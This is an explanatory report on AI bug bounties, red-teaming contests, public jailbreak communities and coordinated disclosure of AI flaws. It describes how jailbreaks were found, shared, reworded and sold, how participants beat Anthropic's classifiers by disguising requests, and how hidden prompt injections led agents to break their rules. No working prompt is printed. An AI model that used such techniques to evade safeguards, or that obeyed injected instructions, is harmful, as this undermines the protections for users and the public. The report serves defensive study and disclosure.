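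*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% threshold far too high, arguing that a flaw can do great damage even if it works in only one situation. It adds that a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need a jailbreak to work only once. This is a good argument about jailbreaks, but OpenAI applies the threshold specifically to agent hijacking. The programme's detailed rules, which the post quotes, do accept attacks that work only some of the time if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke.

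### Six rewards

According to the same post, OpenAI's safety programme rewarded six vulnerabilities between July 2025 and June 2026. The programme launched publicly eight months after July 2025, so it may have begun privately. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded far more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine counted 409 between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month.

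*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* offers three explanations. OpenAI's products may already be robust, which its author considers most likely. Few people may know about the programme or try to enter it, or OpenAI may be judging reports strictly to save money. The first explanation would be good news about the products, but either of the others would mean that the programme is missing failures.

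The number of rewards doesn't show whether flaws are hard to find, the success threshold is too strict, or few people are looking. If OpenAI published how many reports it had received and why it had rejected them, outsiders could narrow down the explanation. Many reports rejected for working only 30% of the time would suggest that the threshold was limiting rewards. Very few reports would suggest that people don't know about the programme or don't think it worth their time. They could also mean that skilled people had tried for weeks and found nothing, because people usually submit a report only when they think they have succeeded.

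Low awareness is probably not the whole explanation, since OpenAI's other bounty on the same platform has received hundreds of successful reports. A researcher who knows about both programmes may well prefer the one with higher rewards. The author recommends advertising the safety bounty inside the chatbot and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, so that people waste less time on flaws that don't qualify.

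### Anthropic's tests before deployment

Most of the published results come from tests of safeguards that weren't yet in use. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a new defence it hadn't deployed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results and describes the defence, a pair of safety classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. To train them, Anthropic had Claude write large numbers of example requests and answers, some permitted by Anthropic's written rules and some forbidden.

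Entrants got a list of ten forbidden questions and had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them in detail with one jailbreak. Nobody found such a universal jailbreak in two months, although 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Anthropic counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

This prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a revised version. The revised classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The roughly 440 prompts that still worked did not necessarily work on a wide range of questions. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

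From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who objected that the company was having the community do its work "with no reward". On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

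Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, mostly by disguising requests or answers so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and for part of the answer to the last one. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

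Anthropic reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, counting only people who passed at least one level. In a footnote, it says 13,960 people tried the challenge in all, with more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The smaller figures are a better measure of skilled effort, though they leave out any skilled people who failed the first level.

Claude graded each answer by comparing it with the answer of a model that had no safeguards, and the participant passed if enough details matched. The grader sometimes refused to grade an answer, about 1% of the time overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded two people who had stopped at the last level, to check that the grader hadn't kept them from winning.

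### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

The 3/n rule that surgeons use for complications can give a rough idea of how much a search that finds nothing proves, with hours of searching in place of operations. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at one per 1,000 hours. A shorter search proves less. For example, Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that about 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal bypass before that model's launch.

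The public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of skilled work. At that rate, a 3,000-hour search would find none about 44% of the time, so the 2024 and 2025 results are compatible with equally strong defences. The revised classifiers may still have been weaker, since Anthropic had made them less restrictive, but we can't tell from these two tests.

But searchers probably don't succeed at a steady rate. All four successes in February came in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of that would have been less than 1%. Possible reasons are that participants had to work through the levels in order, learned as they went, and were offered a cash prize only from the third day. If the challenge had ended after five days, nobody would have beaten the system. This is a reason to prefer continuing bounties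 to short ones, such as the one Anthropic ran for only about a week in May 2025.

A clean result also doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks. Two of the February winners got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak, so a report that counted only universal ones would have left them out. Someone with one dangerous question only needs a jailbreak that works on that question.

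The February challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, but in normal service it could update them or investigate accounts that kept triggering them. But real attackers have no deadline, and people who want to use a jailbreak have little reason to hand it over for a prize.

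Still, motivated people spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that casual attackers will struggle to find one. The result also supports Anthropic's more cautious claim that jailbreaks take far more effort to find when the classifiers are running.

### From prototypes to live systems

When participants find failures before deployment, the developer can repair the safeguard before anyone depends on it. But such tests can't show how the finished product handles attacks, including whether anyone notices them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports that the company moved its participants to the newly released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums.

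One stated aim of the current programme is to check whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. When a jailbreak triggers an alert, staff have a chance to intervene, even if the model answers the question.

OpenAI's programmes also target products in use, but the biology bounty's non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from publishing their findings. Developers can therefore choose which results to publish, and may be tempted to publish only the reassuring ones. Anthropic did disclose in February 2025 that its classifiers had been defeated, though this would have been hard to hide after a public challenge with thousands of participants.

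### Contests that pay for volume

Bounties usually pay for a small number of serious findings. A contest can instead reward people for breaking as many models as they can, as often as they can. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a large contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 simulated workplaces with imitation tools and records. In one workplace, an assistant with access to medical records had to keep each patient's data private. Gray Swan hid the models' names so participants couldn't concentrate on a company they disliked.

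The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest. An automated judge made the first decision on each attack, and experts from the institute could settle appeals. The prize pool was $171,800, with rewards for the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4% of attempts, at less than $3 in prize money per success. The study's 12.7% success rate is per session, and a session may include several attempts. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed into the chat.

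Participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had listed. Some models were much more resistant than others, and Claude models were the most resistant. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

The 62,000 successes represent fewer than 62,000 separate flaws, because participants earned money for quantity and so had a strong incentive to reuse attacks that worked. The repetition helped the researchers see which attacks worked in many situations. They found groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded on at least five kinds of forbidden behaviour and at least two models. Such a group is much better evidence of a failure region than a single bad answer. Attacks that beat the strongest models also tended to work on weaker ones, so developers can learn from attacks on their competitors' models.

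The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt made the models misbehave on 20% to 60% of the listed behaviours, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models. These figures need some caution because many of the attacks had already worked on the same models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and those results are more informative because neither model had been in the contest.

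All of these models are now old. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview that October that developers have since made their models substantially more robust (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). He said that participants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

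Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with a competition on hidden prompt injections, and set new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes. The public platform uses only models with safeguards in place, while vetted testers sometimes attack unprotected ones in private. A human participant must direct each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

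Better safeguards have made it harder to recruit people for these contests. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer in Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules through conversation. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community, but he says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in new people. If the pool of skilled testers shrinks, a drop in successful attacks could reflect fewer capable attackers as well as stronger models.

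### Paying people to find other harms

Bounties can also cover problems other than security and dangerous knowledge, such as bias. In 2021, after users had shown that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm seemed to favour white faces, Twitter released the algorithm's code and offered cash prizes for demonstrating harms in it. The winning entry showed that the algorithm tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Users had already suspected the preference for lighter skin, but the contest gave someone a reason to test all three systematically.

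Twitter held that contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas that later hosted similar events for language models. In 2023, more than 2,000 people there tried to make chatbots from several developers misbehave, including by producing false claims, making biased statements and revealing secrets. At a smaller event in 2024, participants could win money for finding flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, if they showed that its documentation needed to warn users about them. This rule suits failures with no obvious fix, because a developer can correct the documentation straight away.

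Few of the large developers' bounties reward this kind of finding. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that developers should start paying for reports of made-up facts once models produce so few that internal tests no longer find new ones. As long as such errors are common, a bounty would attract an enormous number of reports of a problem developers already know about.

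## How do public jailbreak communities find and spread failures?

Members of jailbreak communities post what they find on forums, in chat groups and on websites, where other people copy and alter it, whereas entrants in private bounties agree not to publish their findings. Most community members do this in their spare time, and no company gives them a list of questions or a deadline.

### Who takes part, and why

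Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the 12 people approached who were not men agreed to talk.

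Most of them did it because they were curious or found it fun. They challenged themselves, and sometimes friends and family, to get a model to suggest crimes or recommend cannibalism. Many also liked the attention, and one recalled a funny ChatGPT reply that about 100,000 people had seen. A few hoped it would lead to a job, and some already tested models for a living.

Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public. One wanted people to stop believing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had his company's models under control. That motive is close to protest. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a different form of protest on social media, in which people use jailbreaks and prompt injections on accounts they suspect of being bots, to expose any that are.

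None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and they deliberately studied people who shared their methods openly. Their interviews therefore reveal little about people who collect jailbreaks to misuse them.

Some people use jailbreaks to get an answer that the model won't otherwise give. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed ordinary chatbot users, and its figures imply that about a quarter of them had tried a jailbreak. Roughly half of those wanted information the chatbot had refused to provide. Testing its limits and entertainment were about equally common reasons, and people could give more than one. Some of these jailbreaks were probably responses to overblocking, where the chatbot had refused a harmless request. Most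 of these users may never have posted in a jailbreak community, but they are a large audience for prompts that others write.

### How one prompt becomes many

The interviewees met on Twitter, Reddit, Slack and Discord, a chat service whose groups, called servers, often require an invitation. One of them thought the active core on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who built on each other's ideas like improvising actors. Someone posts a prompt that worked, and others change the wording, try it on different subjects and models, and post their own results. When a developer updates a model and the prompt stops working, people drop it or look for a variation that still works. Inie and colleagues saw methods stop working from one week to the next during the interview period.

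*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people used to share jailbreak prompts. Uploaded prompts went on the site after a brief check. Users voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and could change their votes later. A fall in a prompt's score could therefore show that it had stopped working, but only if earlier voters came back to test it again. If they had lost interest, a once-popular prompt could stay near the top even after it stopped working.

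Sharing speeds up the search because variations on a working prompt are much more likely to work than prompts written from scratch. Suppose a prompt written from scratch works 1 time in 10,000 and a variation on a working prompt works 1 time in 10. If 100 people make 100 attempts each without sharing results, they will find about one working prompt between them. If someone finds it halfway through and keeps it private, their 50 remaining attempts should produce about five working variations. If they post it immediately, the group's roughly 5,000 remaining attempts should produce about 500. Many of these will be near-duplicates, but together they show how far the failure region extends.

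Members also bring different languages, interests and accounts on different models, so they try variations that no single tester would think of. But a group that concentrates on variations of one success makes fewer attempts at anything new, so it may explore one kind of failure thoroughly and miss others.

Some evidence suggests that these communities are less inventive than people assume. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on several measures of complexity. The attempts weren't much more complex, even in specialist communities, and didn't become so over time, while the models' replies became safer. The study concludes that talk of an escalating arms race is exaggerated. However, a simple prompt can still do harm if it works, and complexity is a poor measure of whether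 it does.

### Shen and colleagues' measurements of 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest measurements of how jailbreaks spread. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly because the people who posted them had labelled them as jailbreaks or put them somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks, though this didn't test whether the prompts worked.

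The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most prolific account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To find prompts that were variations of one another, the researchers compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5, as it was for 0.457% of pairs. Then they used the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many more internal links than would be expected by chance. It found 131 groups, and three other algorithms found between 127 and 140.

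Shen and colleagues use "communities" to mean families of similar prompts, not groups of people. Their method compares wording, so the same idea expressed in completely different words would probably count as a separate family. The 131 families therefore don't necessarily represent 131 separate weaknesses in the models.

About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts, appeared in two of the 14 sources and lasted 42 days. Larger families typically involved 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt a prompt when it works, and that prompts that don't catch on soon disappear. This is plausible, but a prompt may also fail to catch on because few people saw it.

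New families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord, and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The family that the researchers named "Anarchy" spread much more slowly. It started on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In Discord comments, members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, which may explain the delay. The family's last recorded prompt came less than three weeks after it reached Reddit, so a developer that watched only Reddit would have missed most of the time it was active.

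### How long the prompts worked

Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, because prompts can stay online after they stop working. Tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 give better evidence of how long prompts keep working.

For these tests, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and ran each combination five times, making 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject didn't count. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

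| Success rate on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Largest families, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Largest families, best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Smaller families, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Smaller families, best prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the restricted subjects included legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often gave anyway. It answered only 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

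The June version was hardly any better than the March version at resisting these prompts, even though people had been posting many of them publicly for months. By November most had stopped working. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the failed jailbreaks, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the prompts themselves. But when the researchers used software to reword the prompts slightly, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to do better than the original prompt, and members of a jailbreak community could try that many in an afternoon.

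The smaller families of prompts worked almost as well as the large ones until November, and better afterward. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of those came from Discord. Popularity was therefore a poor guide to danger, and a developer that blocked only the best-known prompts would have missed some of the most effective ones.

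All of these success rates are out of date because developers have long since replaced the models tested, and some developers have added much stronger safety classifiers. The results can't show which of today's models is safest or on which subjects they are easiest to jailbreak. The figures on how prompts spread may be less outdated, because they depend more on how people share prompts than on any particular model, but the places where people share them have changed a great deal.

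### Bans and closed groups

Reddit and Discord provided most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected each month until September 2023, when prompt-sharing websites began to provide more than 75%. Reddit's main jailbreak forum still grew, from about 13,500 members when they studied it to more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, and members said they received no warning. Some speculated that Reddit was protecting its deals to sell data to AI companies.

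At about the same time, X (formerly Twitter) announced that its new terms would ban jailbreaking from 15 January 2026 and allow it to close violators' accounts. PiunikaWeb also reports that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks and that people from the banned forum were moving to Discord.

Discord was already important. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and saw 42.9% of them there first. It warns that defenders who watch only formal collections will see an attack after a community has refined it. The bans may have made this worse by moving discussion from a forum that any developer could read to groups that developers have to find and join. But they also make jailbreaks harder to find for people with only a casual interest in misusing a model. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

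Some people also sell jailbreaks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes findings from Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. People discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. The Open Measures researcher says posts on X advertise the jailbreaks and link to the other platforms, but that this is his impression and not a result from his data.

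A hobbyist who wants attention gains by posting a jailbreak, even if the developer then blocks it. But someone who sells jailbreaks has a good reason to keep them off public forums, because they lose the product once the developer blocks it. If more of the trade is now commercial, public posts will represent a smaller share of the jailbreaks people have found.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

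When the interviews took place, people were already publishing failures of each major new model within hours of its release. A few well-known people did much of this, and they still attract attention when models launch. One is Pliny the Liberator, whose claim to have broken Claude Fable 5 is disputed. Such claims often come with a screenshot, but even a genuine screenshot may prove very little.

A screenshot shows one reply but not how many attempts it took, so readers can't tell whether the prompt works every time or once in 500 tries. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues about testers who generate replies to the same prompt until some are toxic. If 12 out of 100 are, they announce that the model is "12% toxic". That figure applies only to that prompt, but it is more informative than a screenshot of one of the 12 replies.

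Jailbreak screenshots, like those from ordinary users, may leave out earlier messages, and anyone with basic editing skills can fake them. The reply may also be less serious than it looks, because a model can give confident instructions that are wrong or too vague to use, and few readers know enough to judge them. If the model appears to reveal its secret instructions, it may have made them up. One interviewee wrote the secret instructions himself so that he could compare the model's reply with the real text and be certain whether it had leaked. People who test a company's finished product usually can't do this.

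Poor record-keeping makes claims harder to check. Most interviewees had no organised system for saving prompts and replies, and several thought they should have one. A developer that asks for the original conversation may find that it no longer exists.

Community members do some of the checking themselves. Shen and colleagues noticed that comments on jailbreak posts often argued about whether the prompt worked. But posted prompts generally do badly in systematic tests. In *PrompTrend*, attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. Some posters may have exaggerated, while others may have been right about a model that the developer later changed. A few prompts may still be very effective despite the low average, so developers should treat each post as a lead to test repeatedly on the current model.

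### The case for and against posting

Public posts are useful to developers because their staff can read them too. Inie and colleagues report that jailbreak collections kept by a few enthusiasts became a resource for the companies whose models were attacked. Many of the methods had stopped working by the time the paper came out, which the researchers attribute partly to the community's openness. Professional testers also learned from the community. One team started with methods from academic research, then rebuilt its toolkit by copying what people on Twitter were doing. Developers also train models on jailbreaks they have collected.

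The public benefits too. One interviewee argued that people who build products on language models need to know about attacks that nobody can yet prevent, because some products are too risky to build. The interviewee had shown someone how to attack a website that made illustrated stories for children. When the second person used the attack, the site produced pictures of beheaded people.

The main objection to posting jailbreaks is that using one often takes only copying and pasting, even though finding it may take skill or luck. Shen and colleagues also found that prompts written for ChatGPT worked on other companies' models. The best of them raised the success rate on Google's PaLM 2 from 53% to 91%. A fix by OpenAI would not have protected Google's users, and a company with few safety staff may take much longer to respond than the one whose model appears in the post.

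If a developer can block a jailbreak and its close variations within hours, misusers gain little from a public post. In 2023, they had months to use a posted jailbreak. Faster fixes strengthen the case for posting jailbreaks publicly, although hasty fixes can cause problems. Some interviewees complained that updates meant to stop jailbreaks also made models' replies bland and evasive.

Whether to publish a jailbreak also depends on who already has it. If a closed group is sharing it, as with the "Anarchy" prompts, secrecy keeps it from the developer but not from the people most likely to misuse it, so exposing it does more good than harm, especially if the developer is told first. If only one well-meaning person knows about it, a public post gives it to people who might never have found it, so a private report is clearly better for anything that could seriously hurt someone. A jailbreak that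 only makes a chatbot swear can go online immediately, because the person most likely to see the result is the one who asked for it.

People can also publish the effect of a jailbreak without the prompt. This warns users and puts pressure on the developer while giving people who want to misuse the model much less to copy. But others can't test the claim, so they have to rely on the poster's reputation or wait for the developer to confirm it.

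## How does a finding reach someone who can fix it?

Security researchers and software companies have spent about 30 years developing a routine for reporting and fixing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company confirms it, the flaw gets an identifier, the company releases a fix, and the details become public after an agreed time. Studies of ordinary software cited in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this improves security and makes companies release fixes much faster. AI developers have borrowed parts of the routine, but every step is harder with an AI model.

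### From private report to publication

The first difficulty is knowing where to send the report. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or couldn't tell which one applied. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. The finder may also not know which company to tell, because a shop's chatbot may run on a model that a second company developed and a third hosts.

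The company then tries to confirm the report. An engineer can usually reproduce a crash in ordinary software by following the finder's steps, but a model may fail on only some tries of the same prompt. If ten tries produce no failure, the engineer can rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

People also expect models to make some mistakes (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024), so one mistake doesn't prove a flaw. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to the company, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once, so the finder and the company have to agree on how often a failure must happen to count as a flaw, which is rarely an issue when software crashes. The finder may also struggle to prove that the flaw ever existed, because users often can't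 see which version of a model they are using, and the failure may disappear when the company changes the model.

Many software flaws get a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw and whether their products have it. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. The catalogue covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a wrong drug dose in a model's answer to a parent doesn't qualify. Even a security problem may not get a number. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies handle such reports, published a note about it, but the weakness didn't get a CVE number. Jailbreaks would also be hard to number,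 because people constantly reword them and nobody has settled when a reworded version counts as a new one.

Cattell and colleagues say that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. A developer might reduce a failure rate from 50% to 2% and then be unable to get it any lower. If the finder has agreed not to publish until the model is fixed, it's unclear whether they can publish at that point, so the two sides would do better to agree on a date or a target failure rate.

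Software companies have a good reason to publish flaws they have fixed, because customers often have to install the fix and need to know it matters. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it for everyone at once and say nothing. The developer of an open model, which people download and run themselves, can't change the copies people already have, so a published jailbreak may work on those copies for as long as anyone uses them. It may also work on other companies' models.

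### A standard report and a place to send it

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form for researchers to report flaws in AI systems. They wanted developers to accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including safety problems that most bounties exclude, and to pay for some of these reports. Developers would also publish rules of engagement, which tell outside testers what they may do. They would offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within those rules.

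Because many flaws affect several companies' models, they also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need it, such as model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could direct the reports. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with its model "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

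Longpre and Appel want the standard report to contain the name of the system, a description of the flaw, steps for reproducing it, figures on how often it occurs, timestamps, the policies it violates, and tags that help staff decide what to deal with first. Longpre and colleagues have since built FLARE-AI, a free web form that collects this information and more.

Suppose a children's nurse notices that a chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine. FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The nurse answers no to all three, so this is a hazard report, and the nurse fills in the relevant fields.

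| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The nurse's email address |
| Systems | Model A, version 3.1, on its developer's website; Model B, from another company |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:20 to 16:45 |
| Session identifier | A link to one of the conversations |
| Type of flaw | False information |
| Description | When asked in Portuguese for an infant's dose of liquid paracetamol, the model sometimes gives ten times the correct amount |
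| Steps to reproduce | 200 questions with different weights and medicine strengths, each asked in a new chat |
| Frequency | Model A: 14 of 200 replies wrong in Portuguese, 0 of 200 in English. Model B: 9 of 200 wrong in Portuguese |
| Impact | Physical harm, severe for any child affected |
| People affected | Infants and their parents |
| Policy violated | The developers' rules on medical safety |
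| Evidence | A file with all 600 replies |
| Publication plans | Not yet public; the nurse plans to publish a warning in 30 days |

The frequency figures are probably the most useful part. Model A gave a wrong dose 7% of the time in Portuguese, so an engineer would need about 40 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. An engineer who didn't know this might give up much sooner. The absence of errors in English suggests that the language matters. The session identifier helps staff find the original conversation in their records, and FLARE-AI can use the names of the two models to suggest sending the report to both developers. The developers would still need to test other medicines and languages.

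The FLARE-AI reporting form has up to 30 fields but requires only six, because the people who find flaws wanted a short form and the companies that receive reports wanted more detail. Existing forms range from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for a database run by MITRE, the non-profit that oversees the CVE catalogue. A short form is likely to attract more reports, but those reports may lack the detail staff need to act on them.

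### When the developer disagrees

A developer might reply to the nurse that its chatbot isn't meant for medical questions. Cattell and colleagues designed a system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure with such disputes in mind. Each developer would publish a detailed model card, a document explaining what the model is for and what its limits are. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description.

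Developers could abuse this by describing their models so narrowly that almost nothing counted as a flaw. The system therefore allows common uses into scope even if the developer didn't foresee them, and an independent panel settles disputes. If many parents were asking about doses, the nurse could argue that this was a common use. An automated check would also try to reproduce reported flaws, so the panel would have fewer factual disputes to settle.

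The panel could also protect developers. Someone who wants a model to look biased can report only the replies that support the accusation, and outsiders may not be able to tell such a report from an honest one.

The 2024 contest to find flaws in the open model OLMo tested this approach. Participants got a detailed model card and had to submit statistically valid reports, and a panel ruled on disputes. The contest showed that the process can work at a single event with a willing non-profit developer. A company with a commercial product to defend may be much less willing to let outsiders overrule it.

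### What exists so far

FLARE-AI, the closest thing to the proposed coordination centre, lets a person send one report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT, MITRE and others helped develop it, and several partners have committed to connecting their systems to it. But it is mainly a form and a delivery system. It doesn't store reports by default, and somebody else has to negotiate publication dates and pursue companies that don't reply. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

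The systems it connects still differ widely. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Most had a place for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the person had reached it, such as through a website or another company's app. Engineers need both details to reproduce a failure. Only Google's and CERT's forms had a field for whether the flaw was already public, which greatly affects its urgency.

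Common standards for reporting AI incidents are at an early stage. The international standards body ISO is working on one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a reporting framework that some governments, including the Dutch, use to share information internally.

### What confidentiality agreements hide

The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties help prevent working jailbreaks from spreading. They also make it easier for a company to give outsiders access to safeguards and test questions that it wants to keep private.

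In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for a time and then publishes it. This gives the company a deadline to fix the flaw and lets customers learn about it. If the finder agrees to permanent secrecy, the company loses that deadline and customers may never find out.

Other developers may not learn about the flaw either. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may well have the same weakness, and a bounty entrant who has signed an agreement may not be free to warn them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement that could help, to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. But it covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons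 and advanced cyberattacks, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of its use as unclear. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that pays for a jailbreak tells the others about it.

Companies could keep the techniques secret while publishing how many successful reports they received, which models were affected and whether the jailbreaks still work. This would give an attacker very little help, so the strong case for keeping a biological jailbreak secret doesn't justify withholding the number of jailbreaks.

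### Legal threats and account bans

Researchers who haven't joined a bounty aren't bound by such an agreement, but they may also have no permission to test. Longpre and Appel warn that terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. A company could sue a researcher for breaking its terms or close the researcher's account. Losing the account is enough to stop a researcher from checking whether a fix works. The company may also close an account by mistake, because a researcher who sends hundreds of dangerous requests looks a lot like an attacker.

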